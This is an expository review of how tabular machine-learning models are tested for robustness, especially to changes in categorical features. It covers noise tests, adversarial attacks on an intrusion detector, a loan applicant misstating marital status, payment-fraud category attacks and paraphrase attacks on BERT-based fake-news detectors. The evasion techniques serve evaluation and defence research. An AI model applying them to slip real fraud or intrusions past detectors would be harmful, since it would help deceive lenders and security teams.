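Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, take a stricter position and perturb only numeric features, citing the Wells Fargo paper. They argue that changing a category such as gender makes no sense because the record would mean something completely different.

They summarise the error on a whole test set. For a noise level σ, their robustness value is the smallest θ for which

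P(error on the perturbed data ≤ θ) ≥ 95%.

They estimate θ by repeatedly adding noise to the test set and recording the error each time. A smaller θ means a more robust network. Each numeric entry receives noise with probability p. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times the feature's own, and they round whole-number features. For classifiers, the error is a version of the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the true class. The score is 0 for perfect predictions, 0.25 for a two-class model that always answers 50%, and 1 for confident predictions that are always wrong.

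Their heart-disease network has 28 inputs, of which six are continuous, three are ordinal (ranked) and 19 encode categories. It classified 85.3% of test patients correctly, with an error of 0.106 before any noise. The table shows θ at the highest noise level, σ = 1, read from the S-shaped curve that Levene and Harris fitted to their results.

| Numeric entries perturbed | θ as a multiple of the original error | θ |
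|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.37 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.169 |
| 75% | 1.78 | 0.189 |
| 100% | 1.94 | 0.205 |

When every numeric entry is perturbed, the error grows slowly up to about σ = 0.16, where θ is 1.18 times the original error, and then grows faster. Levene and Harris recommend this bend as the threshold for judging the network. At that point, the error has risen by 0.019. The reported accuracy corresponds to 64 correct answers out of 75. In a test set of 75 patients, the error would rise by more than 0.019 if the predictions for two patients went from perfect to completely wrong, so a bound on the average error does little to limit the error for any one patient.

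The heart-disease network's error never doubles within the tested range, whereas the error of the breast-cancer network, which has 30 continuous inputs, doubles at σ = 0.30. The breast-cancer error starts at only 0.020, so doubling it takes a much smaller increase, and the difference doesn't show that the heart-disease network is more robust. By σ = 1, the fitted error curve has risen slightly more for heart disease (0.099) than for breast cancer (0.085), even though at most nine of the heart-disease network's 28 inputs change.

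Levene and Harris also rank their datasets with an index based on the shape of each curve, after removing its vertical scale. Heart disease is less robust than breast cancer by this index. But the index is a poor guide to how much noise a network can tolerate. Its top-ranked network, which predicts US cancer deaths from the calendar year, has an error that doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower noise level than for any other network.

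### When categories need a test of their own

The argument about gender is sound if a perturbation represents a slightly different patient, but weaker if it represents an error in the record. When a clerk enters the wrong sex or diagnostic code, the patient and the correct diagnosis stay the same, and the hospital needs to know whether the prediction also stays the same. The argument would also rule out much of the numeric noise in the same experiment. At σ = 1, a typical draw moves each measurement by a large part of its normal spread among patients. The altered record may well describe someone with a different state of health, but the test still counts the original diagnosis as correct.

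Prakash R and colleagues support leaving categories out, except when a model's predictors are mostly categorical. The heart-disease network seems to fit that exception, because 19 of its 28 inputs (68%) are categorical. One-hot encoding may inflate that share by turning one clinical fact into several inputs, but categories still make up a large part of the network's input. The credit-card results suggest that the exception is too narrow. Only three of the 23 credit-card inputs were categorical, but including them still changed which model looked least stable. How strongly a model relies on its categories is a better criterion than how many it has, and a tester can measure this before deciding what to hold fixed.

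The lack of a distance is also a smaller obstacle for a random test than for a proof, because a proof needs a region with a boundary between near and far, while a random test needs only probabilities, such as how often staff record one category when another is true. Prakash R and colleagues come close to this when they describe their pseudo-distance as a way to set such probabilities without writing out a large table.

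In *Implementing the Perturbation Approach for Reliability Assessment*, Staudinger, Großauer and colleagues already base their perturbations of numeric features on known errors. They predict flight delays and perturb each weather reading by the published accuracy of its sensor, for example 5 degrees for wind direction. If any single change alters a prediction, they mark that prediction as unreliable. One of their models was right in 50% of the marked cases and 76% of the others. They treat uncertainty within a category the same way. Their data record an aircraft's type but not its subtype, and dimensions differ between subtypes (the wingspan of a Boeing 737 varies from 93 to 113 feet), so they also perturb measurements that depend on the aircraft, such as tail height.

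Another option is to erase entries. *FlagGAM* (2026) tests eight models on heart-disease, census and bank-marketing data, first by adding noise to half of the numeric entries and leaving categories alone, and separately by erasing half of all entries. On average, erasing entries did more damage to every model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of categories, because losing a number is worse than receiving a noisy one. But erasing entries does test the categorical features without requiring a distance between categories. Where a model cannot handle missing values, the experiment fills in the most common category, so many of the erased categories are in effect swapped for another.

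A tester who uses recorded error rates for categories needs to report results separately for draws with a wrong category. Suppose staff enter "self-employed" for 1% of employed applicants, and the applicant with z = 0.44 is tested, again with income noise of 0.02. The lender refuses about 0.7% of all draws, which looks negligible, but it refuses 69% of the draws with the wrong employment status.

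## An intrusion detector attacked with valid and invalid categories

Attacks are programs that search for input changes that alter a model's answer, so they can find rare failures that random noise would miss. Most come from image research, where every input is a pixel value on the same scale. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present a testing tool called AURORA and use it to attack an intrusion detector with two categorical features. They ran each attack once as designed and once with a repair step that turns the result back into valid categories.

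### Four features and four attacks

The detector is a CatBoost model, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It reads four features of a network connection: the number of bytes the source sent, the longest gap between its packets, the protocol (such as TCP or UDP) and the connection's state. It sorted connections into benign traffic and three kinds of attack with 99.7% accuracy. Silva and colleagues took 1,000 test connections, 737 of them malicious, and tried four attacks:

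- Boundary Attack starts from a heavily changed input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the recorded one for as long as the class stays wrong.
- HopSkipJump works similarly but uses the model's answers to estimate which direction to move in.
- ZOO changes the inputs very slightly and follows the resulting changes in the model's confidence.
- A2PM, the only one designed for tables, switches whole categories and moves numbers within limits that the tester sets.

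Each attack has an untargeted version, which succeeds if the predicted class changes at all, and a targeted version, which succeeds only if the detector classifies a malicious connection as "benign".

ZOO never succeeded. Silva's (2025) dissertation on the same tool, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attributes this to the number of queries ZOO needs. A simpler explanation for a tree model is that its confidence stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, so tiny changes give ZOO no gradient to follow. ZOO also stopped after about two seconds, whereas Boundary Attack ran for seven minutes.

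### A connection in every state at once

Without repair, HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for State, which should contain only zeros and ones. The mean of every State column was above 700. The attack succeeded on 818 connections, and about 800 inputs had a non-zero value in each State column, so nearly every successful input had non-zero values for nearly all possible states at once.

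The attack's starting point is a likely source of these invalid category values. All the pixels in an image share one range, so an image attack can draw every starting value between the overall minimum and maximum of the data. In network data, the overall maximum may be a byte count, so the same method can give a category column a huge starting value. The detector does not push such values back down, because a tree only checks whether an input exceeds a threshold, and a tree trained on zeros and ones treats 247,739 in a State column the same as 1.

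The repair rounds byte counts to whole numbers, then sets the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. AURORA applies the repair once, after the attack finishes, then checks whether the repaired input still changes the prediction. The table shows the results as percentages, with distances for the untargeted version.

| Attack | Prediction changed | Malicious classed as benign | Distance | Prediction changed, after discount |
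|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2 | 84.5 | 2.05 | 89.2 |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9 | 48.3 | 4.0 | 42.9 |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 9.4 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| HopSkipJump, unrepaired | 81.8 | 100 | 147.2 | 0.12 |
| Boundary Attack, unrepaired | 68.8 | 100 | 147.2 | 0.10 |
| ZOO, either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair roughly halved HopSkipJump's success rate and removed most of Boundary Attack's successes, probably because it chooses the new category almost arbitrarily. If three State columns hold 512, 498 and 730, the trees treat all three as 1, but the repair keeps only the third, which may have had nothing to do with the wrong answer. Consistent with this, the repaired inputs included every state, even those such as CLO and URH that occurred in none of the 1,000 recorded connections.

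A repaired input can still be impossible, because the repair handles each categorical feature separately. The repair could pair the protocol UDP with the state RST, which presumably marks a connection that ended in a TCP reset. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies between features to future work.

The successes show how much the detector relies on its categories, but even the valid ones do not measure how easily an intruder could evade it. An intruder cannot simply choose a connection's state, which records how the exchange between two machines went, and an attack designed for TCP may not work over UDP. AURORA calculates distance by summing the median change in each feature across an attack's successes. Each changed category counts as 2, so a distance of 4.0 means that at least half of HopSkipJump's repaired successes changed the protocol and at least half changed the state. The medians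 for the two numeric features add almost nothing. A numeric-only check would therefore have excluded the changes that did most to fool this detector.

### How far apart are two categories?

To measure distance over mixed features, a tester has to decide what size of numeric change is equivalent to a change of category. For categories, AURORA uses the Hamming distance, counted over encoded positions rather than features. A change from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) alters two positions, so its Hamming distance is 2. Its Euclidean (straight-line) distance is √(1² + 1²) = √2, about 1.41. Each distance is the same for any two different categories, however alike they are. The Wells Fargo researchers tried to solve this problem with their pseudo-distances.

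He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, argue that the fixed distance of a category change unbalances attacks. A numeric change can fool a model at a much smaller Euclidean distance, so a limit on distance either rules out most category changes or allows very large numeric changes. They standardise numeric features, so a distance of 1 is one standard deviation. For census data, where the standard deviation of age is about 13.6 years, the two measures compare as follows.

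| Change to one person | Euclidean distance | AURORA's distance |
|---|---|---|
| One year older | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Four years older | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Four numeric features, half a standard deviation each | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| One category changed | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| Two categories changed | 2.0 | 4.0 |

By Euclidean distance, changing someone's marital status is equivalent to making them 19 years older. AURORA's distance makes it equivalent to about 27 years.

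He and colleagues avoid the comparison by attacking a compressed version of the data. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns each row into a short list of numbers (16 for the census data) and a decoder turns the list back into a row. The attack changes the list by an amount δ and looks for the smallest value of

λ × (the original class's remaining lead, or 0 if it has none) + ‖δ‖²,

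where λ sets how much fooling the model matters compared with keeping δ small. For each categorical feature, the decoder outputs a probability for every value and keeps the most likely one, so the result always has valid categories.

On the census data, this attack fooled a neural network for 51% of 500 people, while FGSM, a standard image attack that moves every input by a fixed amount, fooled it for 96%. But He and colleagues classified 78% of FGSM's results as outliers, inputs unlike the training data, compared with 17% of their own. Their attack fooled the network without producing an outlier for 43% of people, and FGSM did so for 21%. On a dataset of phishing websites, all of FGSM's results were outliers.

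The comparison favours the new attack because He and colleagues measure outliers in the same compressed space where their attack keeps changes small. Their formula also compares a distance with a limit meant for the squared distance. If the code follows the formula, the test is much more lenient than the 95% level they state.

The compressed distance does not count the mistakes that the encoder and decoder make even when δ is zero. They recover 98.6% of categories on the census data but only 74% on the German credit data, where on average almost three of a customer's 11 categories change before the attack begins. He et al. attribute this to the dataset having only 1,000 rows. Their attack fooled the neural network for just 9% of these customers, while FGSM fooled it for 99%.

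### AURORA's threshold

AURORA discounts successes that lie too far from the recorded inputs. For C categorical features, the threshold is

T = 2C + the sum of |median(Xⱼ)| over all numeric features j,

where Xⱼ contains the recorded values of feature j. If D is the attack's distance and x is the amount by which D exceeds T, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

- 1 if D is at most T
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is above 0 but at most T
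- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is larger than T.

For each invalid case, such as a one-hot group with two active values, AURORA adds a penalty of C × T/10 to the distance, but only if the distance already exceeds the threshold. The intrusion detector has two categorical features, and T was about 4.03. The multiplier for unrepaired HopSkipJump is about 0.0014, which reduces 81.8% to 0.12%.

The term 2C, which Silva describes as an allowance of one change per categorical feature, lets an attack replace a person's whole categorical profile without any discount. In the loan model, C is 1, so T is 2.5 if the median income is z = 0.5. Suppose an attack turns the employed applicant with z = 0.44 into an unemployed person with no income. The distance is 2 + 0.44 = 2.44, which is below T, so the change counts in full as a realistic perturbation.

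An impossible applicant can also count in full. The applicant who is nine-tenths employed, with z = 0.34, differs from the recorded one in two encoded positions and by 0.1 in income, which gives a distance of 2.1. This distance is below the threshold, so AURORA adds no penalty for the fractional values.

An attack can also use the allowance for categories on numeric changes. On the intrusion data, the medians contribute only about 0.03 to the threshold, but an attack that changes neither category can make numeric changes totaling up to 4.03 without a discount, more than a hundred times the medians' contribution.

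The median is a poor basis for the numeric allowance because it measures where a feature's values lie rather than their spread. A median temperature of 15 °C adds 15 to the threshold, but the same temperature in kelvins adds 288. If a symmetric feature is standardised, its median becomes 0 and adds nothing.

Silva's dissertation shows how much scaling matters. It tests a CatBoost model on unscaled traffic data and a neural network on standardised data, using more features than the later study. The threshold was 1,277,308 for the trees and 12.08 for the network, yet the unrepaired Boundary Attack's distance was nearly the same for both, at 474 and 459. The attack changed 73% of the trees' predictions, and the adjustment left that figure unchanged. It changed 81% of the network's predictions, which the adjustment reduced to 0.11%. On the unscaled data, the adjustment reduced the weight of A2PM's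 only success, a valid input, while leaving the invalid ones at full weight.

This affected the comparison between the two models. AURORA's robustness score is

100 − (targeted success rate + rate of changed predictions + relative loss of accuracy) / 3,

with all three as percentages. The first two include the distance adjustment and the third does not. The worst-case version takes the highest value of each across all attacks. Silva reports worst-case scores of 48 for the trees and 61 for the network, so the network looks more robust. With no discount for either model, the trees would still score 48 but the network would score 0, because unrepaired HopSkipJump succeeded every time. If the unrepaired attacks on the trees had received a discount as steep as the network's, the trees would have scored at least 71. The trees come out ahead whenever both models receive the same treatment.

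### Four scores for one detector

Silva and colleagues report two scores for each set of attacks on the 2026 detector. The standard score uses averages across attacks instead of the highest values.

| Attacks included | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM and the repaired attacks | 65 | 13 |
| The unrepaired attacks | 83 | 73 |

AURORA labels the same detector "not robust" at a score of 13 and "robust" at a score of 73. Silva and colleagues warn that the scores in the second row show how a user can misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks.

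The repair explains only part of the gap in the worst-case scores. The three highest values behind the 13 all come from A2PM, which the second row leaves out. With only the repaired image attacks, the worst-case score would be about 56. The 73 depends almost entirely on the discount. Without it, the unrepaired attacks would give a score of 12, close to the 13 from A2PM, so impossible inputs would have led to roughly the right verdict by accident. The discount correctly removes this bad evidence of weakness, but the formula then counts the lack of evidence as robustness, which makes a fragile detector look robust.

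The standard score has a similar flaw. An attack that never succeeds raises the average, so a tester can improve a model's score by adding useless attacks. Leaving ZOO out of the first row would lower the standard score by more than ten points.

### What a failed attack shows

Unlike a verifier, an attack cannot prove that no counterexample exists, so a failed attack is equivalent to "unknown". Without repair, for example, the targeted version of Boundary Attack got all 737 malicious connections classified as benign. Each of these would also count as a success for the untargeted version, which accepts any change of class. But the untargeted version succeeded on only 688 connections, so it missed counterexamples for at least 49.

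The repaired attacks missed many more counterexamples. A2PM changed the prediction for 892 connections and repaired HopSkipJump for 429, so A2PM found counterexamples for at least 463 connections where HopSkipJump did not. A2PM's successes also had a smaller distance, 2.05 compared with 4.0, and it took a fifth of a second instead of more than three minutes. A2PM switches whole categories from the start, while HopSkipJump searches through inputs that the repair then replaces. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at every step of the attack, much as the one-hot constraints do inside a proof.

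Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested this idea on neural networks for loan default and payment fraud. They compared an attack whose invalid results they discarded at the end with one that repaired its input after every step. In the loan data, one rule is that the monthly instalment must match the loan's amount, interest rate and term. Discarding invalid results left an average of 3.7 valid successes over three runs. Recalculating the instalment after every step gave 2,071. Also blocking changes to fields that a borrower cannot control raised this to 2,832, because it prevented violations of other rules. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a low count after filtering may reflect an inefficient attack rather than a robust model.

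Repairing the input at every step does not guarantee a thorough search either. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabICL, a pretrained model that classifies table rows by comparing them with labelled examples. On a dataset of web addresses, its accuracy on the attacked inputs was 96.7% before any change. An attack that follows the model's gradients and repairs the input at each step reduced accuracy to 82.9%. Adding a second attack, which searches directly for valid inputs that fool the model, reduced it to 20.2%. Accuracy fell by more than half when that search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50.

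On the payment data, Zeng and colleagues applied the same one-hot repair as AURORA, but after every step, and the number of valid successes rose from 0 to 93.7. None of those successes changed a category, because the attack could move each encoded input by at most 0.1. The recorded category stayed at 0.9 or above and the others at 0.1 or below, so the repair, which keeps the largest value, always restored the recorded category. In effect, the attack changed only numeric features.

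The same arithmetic probably explains a result in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024). They found that FGSM and a related attack, both with a limit of 0.3, never changed anyone's recorded race or sex, and concluded that these attacks could not. DeepFool, which has no such limit, changed race in 10% of its attacks on a neural network trained on census data.

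## The loan applicant who misstates marital status: when fixed categories hide a weakness

A loan applicant can misstate categorical features as well as numeric ones. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give the example of a married customer who realises or guesses that a lender's model favours unmarried people and claims to be unmarried to get a loan. Suppose the lender has proved that the model refuses this customer at every income within 5% of the recorded one. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the marital status on the form is true. A check that perturbs every feature by at most a small ε would not cover the lie either.

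### Rules, costs and a budget

Calzavara and colleagues describe an attacker by a set of rules R and a budget K. Each rule has the form

[a, b] → [δₗ, δᵤ], for feature f, at cost k.

Each rule lets the attacker add any amount from δₗ to δᵤ to feature f if its current value is from a to b, using k of the budget. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and repeat them until the budget runs out. Unlike a box, this format can describe a change that goes in one direction only or depends on the current value. It also forces a trade-off between features, since changing one leaves less of the budget for the others.

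Suppose a lender uses a small decision tree that approves unmarried applicants with incomes above 37,000 and married applicants with incomes above 40,000. A married applicant earns 36,000. There are two rules:

- If the form says "married", change it to "unmarried", at a cost of 3.
- If the stated income is at most 100,000, add up to 2,000, at a cost of 2.

With marital status coded as 1 for married and 0 for unmarried, the first rule is [1, 1] → [−1, −1]. A budget of 5 allows the following combinations.

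| Changes | Cost | Status on the form | Highest income on the form | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | married | 36,000 | refuse |
| Income once | 2 | married | 38,000 | refuse |
| Income twice | 4 | married | 40,000 | refuse |
| Status | 3 | unmarried | 36,000 | refuse |
| Status and income | 5 | unmarried | 38,000 | approve |

Only the last combination gets the loan, so a lender who tested the two rules separately would miss it.

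For a single tree with rules like these, a program can find the successful lie without listing combinations. Each rule concerns one feature, so the program can find the lowest-cost way to meet a leaf's condition on each feature and add up the costs. Reaching the leaf for unmarried applicants above 37,000 costs 3 + 2 = 5, which is within the applicant's budget. Reaching the leaf for married applicants above 40,000 takes three income changes and costs 6.

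### The tree and the attacker as one program

Calzavara and colleagues use a method that also works for attackers whose behaviour does not fit the rule format. Their tool, TreeCert, translates the tree into a series of if-statements and the attacker into a loop. Each round picks a rule at random, checks that the current value and remaining budget allow it, makes a random permitted change and reduces the budget accordingly. The loop can stop after any round, and the tree then classifies the altered input.

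Running this program many times would only be a random test. TreeCert instead uses abstract interpretation, a technique that covers all possible runs at once by tracking conditions that hold in every run. If s is the number of times the attacker has used the status rule and t the number of times for the income rule, the conditions for the applicant above are

3s + 2t ≤ 5, married = 1 − s, and 36,000 ≤ income ≤ 36,000 + 2,000t,

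with s and t at least 0. Like the forest verifier Silva, TreeCert then checks whether every leaf that such an input can reach has the correct label. If not, it reports that an attack within the budget may exist.

The conditions can allow more than the rules do, so TreeCert may raise false alarms, but it cannot miss an attack. For a category rule, fractions could again cause the false alarms. Suppose the analysis lets s be 0.5, and the tree treats any value of "married" up to 0.5 as unmarried. Half a lie then uses 1.5 of the budget and leaves 3.5 for income, enough to add 3,500. A married applicant on 34,000 would appear able to reach 37,500 as an unmarried person and get the loan. Without fractions, that applicant can reach only 36,000 as unmarried or 38,000 as married, and the lender refuses both.

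Calzavara and colleagues tested TreeCert on census incomes, house prices and wine quality. For comparison, they used a slower method that enumerates attacks to compute the true error rate under attack. The table shows error rates in per cent at the largest budget for each dataset.

| Data | Rows | Without attack | Under attack | TreeCert's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 29,169 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
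| House | 21,613 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 24 | 38 | 40 |

TreeCert raised a false alarm for at most 3% of the inputs whose predictions no attack could change. On the census data, it always finished in under an hour, while the enumeration's running time about tripled with each increase in budget and was more than 12 hours at a budget of 100.

None of these experiments includes the lie about marital status. All twelve rules are numeric, such as raising age by a year at a cost of 10 for anyone aged 40 or under, so the published figures come from a numeric-only check, though its limit is more flexible than ε. Some rules are also hard to take literally. In the house data, raising the average size of the 15 nearest neighbours' homes by 50 square feet has the same cost as adding 50 square feet to the seller's own.

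### What cheap category changes do to a model

An earlier paper, *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), trains forests of decision trees to withstand a rule-based attacker. Its rules for census data let a divorced or separated person claim never to have married, at a cost of 1. A false claim about type of work or occupation also costs 1. Lowering the stated education by one level costs 20, and the two numeric changes cost 50 and 100.

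At the smallest budget, 30, an attacker can make all three false claims and change education by one step but cannot make either numeric change, so this run in effect tests only categorical changes. Forests trained with Treant classified 85.0% of people correctly under this attack, compared with 81.3% for one of two rival training methods and 85.0% for the other. All these models were trained to resist the attack, so the results show that a defence is possible but don't measure how much damage the false claims would do to a model without one.

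The clearest measurement of that damage comes from payment fraud. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, give each change of category a price in dollars and set the price to infinity if the change is impossible. In their tests on the IEEE-CIS dataset of card transactions, a fraudster can change only three features, all of them categorical:

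- the device type, for $0.10
- the email domain, for $0.12 (a Yahoo address) to $50 or more
- the card type, for $20 to $25, the price of a stolen card.

With a budget of $10, which is too little to buy another card, the attack reduced a random forest's accuracy from 83.6% to 48.0%. The accuracy of CatBoost, the kind of model used in the intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues attacked, fell from 76.5% to 51.1%. If these categories had been fixed, the fraudster could have changed nothing, and the forest's accuracy would have stayed at 83.6%.

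The drop is worse than it looks because the attack only disguises fraud as legitimate payments. The researchers balanced the data. If that made half of the test payments fraudulent, the forest caught at most 29% of the fraud after the attack, even if it had caught all of it before.

Kireev and colleagues also show that the weakness can be fixed. They train a neural network against the attack, and it learns to represent each category as a list of numbers. They then merge categories with nearly identical lists, so a forest trained on the result handles them identically. Such a forest was 81.0% accurate with and without the attack. Deleting the manipulable features is simpler but can reduce accuracy more. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022), an earlier paper on the same dataset, blanking out all three features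 lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%.

Recent tests of financial models still tend not to change categories. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a neural network that predicts credit default, moving standardised inputs by up to 0.05 and locking fields that a customer could not change or that auditors check closely. The attack reduced the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar lists merchant category and device data among the things an attacker can manipulate, but a step of 0.05 is too small to change a one-hot category, even an unlocked one. The test exposed a weakness in the numeric features, but if the model had passed, the lender still would not have known whether it could withstand a change of device.

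A tester may not notice that categories stayed fixed. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on several datasets, including the Adult census data, where 99 of the 105 encoded inputs are categorical. Apart from PGD, which repeats the FGSM step many times, the attacks mostly changed numeric features and left the categorical ones largely unchanged.

### Why many categorical changes are hard to check

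Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, describe the search for the most damaging category changes as a knapsack problem. In the standard version, a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable set of items to carry. Here the items are changes of category, the limit is the number of features that may change, and the value is how far the changes push the model towards a wrong answer. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. For most models it is also harder than the standard version, because the effect of one change depends on which other changes are made.

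With 20 features of five values each, there are about 17 million ways to change up to five of them. A greedy search avoids trying them all by adding one change at a time and keeping the most damaging. By the formula in *AdvCat*, five rounds take about 2,600 queries to the model, because each round also retries subsets of the earlier changes. A method that learns which features seem most promising needs about 105 queries. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, used between a tenth and a third of the computation needed by the methods they compared. These methods are all attacks, so they cannot prove that a model is robust.

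Orsini and colleagues applied their searches to models with only categorical inputs. A check that perturbs only numeric features would change nothing in these inputs, so every input would pass. Some of the models detect fake news, and for these the search can replace a word or sentence with a paraphrase from a fixed list. Another model, DeepLog, reads computer logs in windows of ten entries and raises an alarm when the latest entry is not among those it predicted. The table shows results for four models, in per cent.

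| Model and measure | Permitted changes | Before | Greedy search | Cheapest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, simple word-based network: accuracy | 35% of sentences | 92 | 55 | 57 |
| News articles, network using BERT: accuracy | 35% of sentences | 82 | 13 | 19 |
| Short political statements, network using BERT: accuracy | 10% of words | 61 | 20 | 33 |
| DeepLog: abnormal sessions detected | 5 entries per window, in 30% of windows | 55 | 0 | 2.6 |

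BERT is a language model that turns text into numbers. The network that used it was far more fragile on the news articles than the simpler network, though its accuracy before the attack was only ten points lower.

The DeepLog result is weaker evidence of a security hole than the zero makes it look. AdvCat replaces every category with an arbitrary number before the test, to protect private data and to work in any field. It therefore cannot check whether an altered log still describes an intrusion, although Orsini and colleagues do let users add rules about which changes are realistic. Five entries are half a window, and an intruder who really avoided half of the suspicious actions might no longer be doing any harm. The paraphrases are a fairer test because they are meant to preserve the meaning, so a false story should remain false.

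### Reasons to hold a category fixed

Djilani and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who can alter any input as long as the result obeys basic constraints, such as a non-negative salary. This gives the applicant too much freedom, and there are good reasons to keep some features fixed.

A lender checks some answers against records or already holds the record. The credit-card rules in *Treant* let a customer reduce a recorded payment delay by one month. But the bank keeps that record, so the customer can change it only by paying earlier, unless the bank makes a mistake.

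Other changes are impossible, but often in only one direction. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of an email domain, rr.com, that no longer accepts new users. A fraudster cannot get an rr.com address, but someone who has one can easily switch to Gmail. Holding the feature fixed for everyone would rule out both changes, although only one is impossible.

The third reason is that a change can make a different answer correct. If an employed applicant really becomes self-employed, the risk of default may change, and the model's prediction should be able to change with it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso reject this as a ground for excluding an attack. They count any feasible, affordable change that gets the attacker what they want as a threat, even if it changes the true class. This is persuasive for payment fraud, because a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent on any device.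 It is less persuasive for their own test on home loans, where each extra dollar of income costs the applicant one dollar. An applicant who really earns more may deserve the loan, in which case the model is right to approve it.

A customer who wrongly ticks "divorced" has the same income, debts and household as before, so the model's answer should not change. The same is true of the clerk's error in a patient's record. An actual divorce is different because it changes the customer's situation.

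### Three questions to ask of each feature

These arguments suggest three questions for deciding whether a feature may change in a check:

1. Can its recorded value be wrong or falsified?
2. Does the change leave the right answer the same?
3. What does the change cost?

None of them is about whether the feature is numeric or categorical. The table applies them to four examples.

| Feature | Wrong or falsified? | Same right answer? | Cost | In the check |
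|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age on a loan form | by typing error, or by a lie if nobody checks | yes, if only the record is wrong | high if the lender sees an identity document | fix if verified, otherwise test likely errors |
| Marital status on a loan form | yes, the applicant states it | yes, for a lie | almost nothing, unless the lender asks for proof | vary unless verified |
| Debug-section flag in a program file | yes, the program's author controls it | yes, the program remains malicious | almost nothing | switch between 0 and 1 |
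| Network protocol | seldom wrong, but an attacker may choose it | only if the attack still works | from very little to impossible | vary only for attacks that work over both protocols |

A numeric-only check would vary age because it is numeric, even if the lender copied it from a passport. When staff type age in by hand, a small ε also describes the likely errors poorly, since swapping the digits of 27 gives 72, a change of 45 years.

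The cost of a lie about marital status depends on the lender's procedures. In *Treant* it is one twentieth of the cost of a one-level lie about education. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso put both at $1,000, assuming the applicant has to forge documents or permanently change status. They also compare the cost with the gain, since $1,000 is too much to spend on a $500 loan but little for a mortgage. A lie may also need supporting lies, since an applicant who claims to be single cannot list a spouse's income. *CaFA* (2025) accounts for such links by looking for low-cost changes that satisfy the constraints of a database. A fairness query might also cover marital status, but only if the tester has listed it as a sensitive attribute.

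Robinette and colleagues were right that changing the debug flag by 0.001 is meaningless, but that doesn't justify holding the flag fixed. Debug information helps programmers find faults, but a program normally runs without it, so a malware author can remove the debug section. A useful check would switch the flag completely and adjust related features, such as file size.

Whether verification should let the protocol field vary depends on the attack. An intruder can scan for open ports over TCP or UDP, so a detector should recognise both kinds of scan. Guessing passwords over SSH normally requires TCP, so changing the protocol field to UDP would describe an attack that does not work.

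When a feature costs an attacker little to change, a tester can let it take any value. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, divide features into low-cost and high-cost ones. They prove, among other properties, that if a model labels an input malicious with high confidence, for example 0.98, no change to the low-cost features can make the model label it benign. They trained a detector of spam accounts on Twitter to satisfy five properties at once. Compared with an ordinary model, its detection rate was 5.4% lower and its false-alarm rate 0.1% higher.

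The questions also make the search much smaller by limiting it to plausible changes. The three false claims in *Treant* concern three different features, and each allows only one new value, so there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations per person. A tester could cover them all, together with small numeric errors, by running one numeric-only check per combination.
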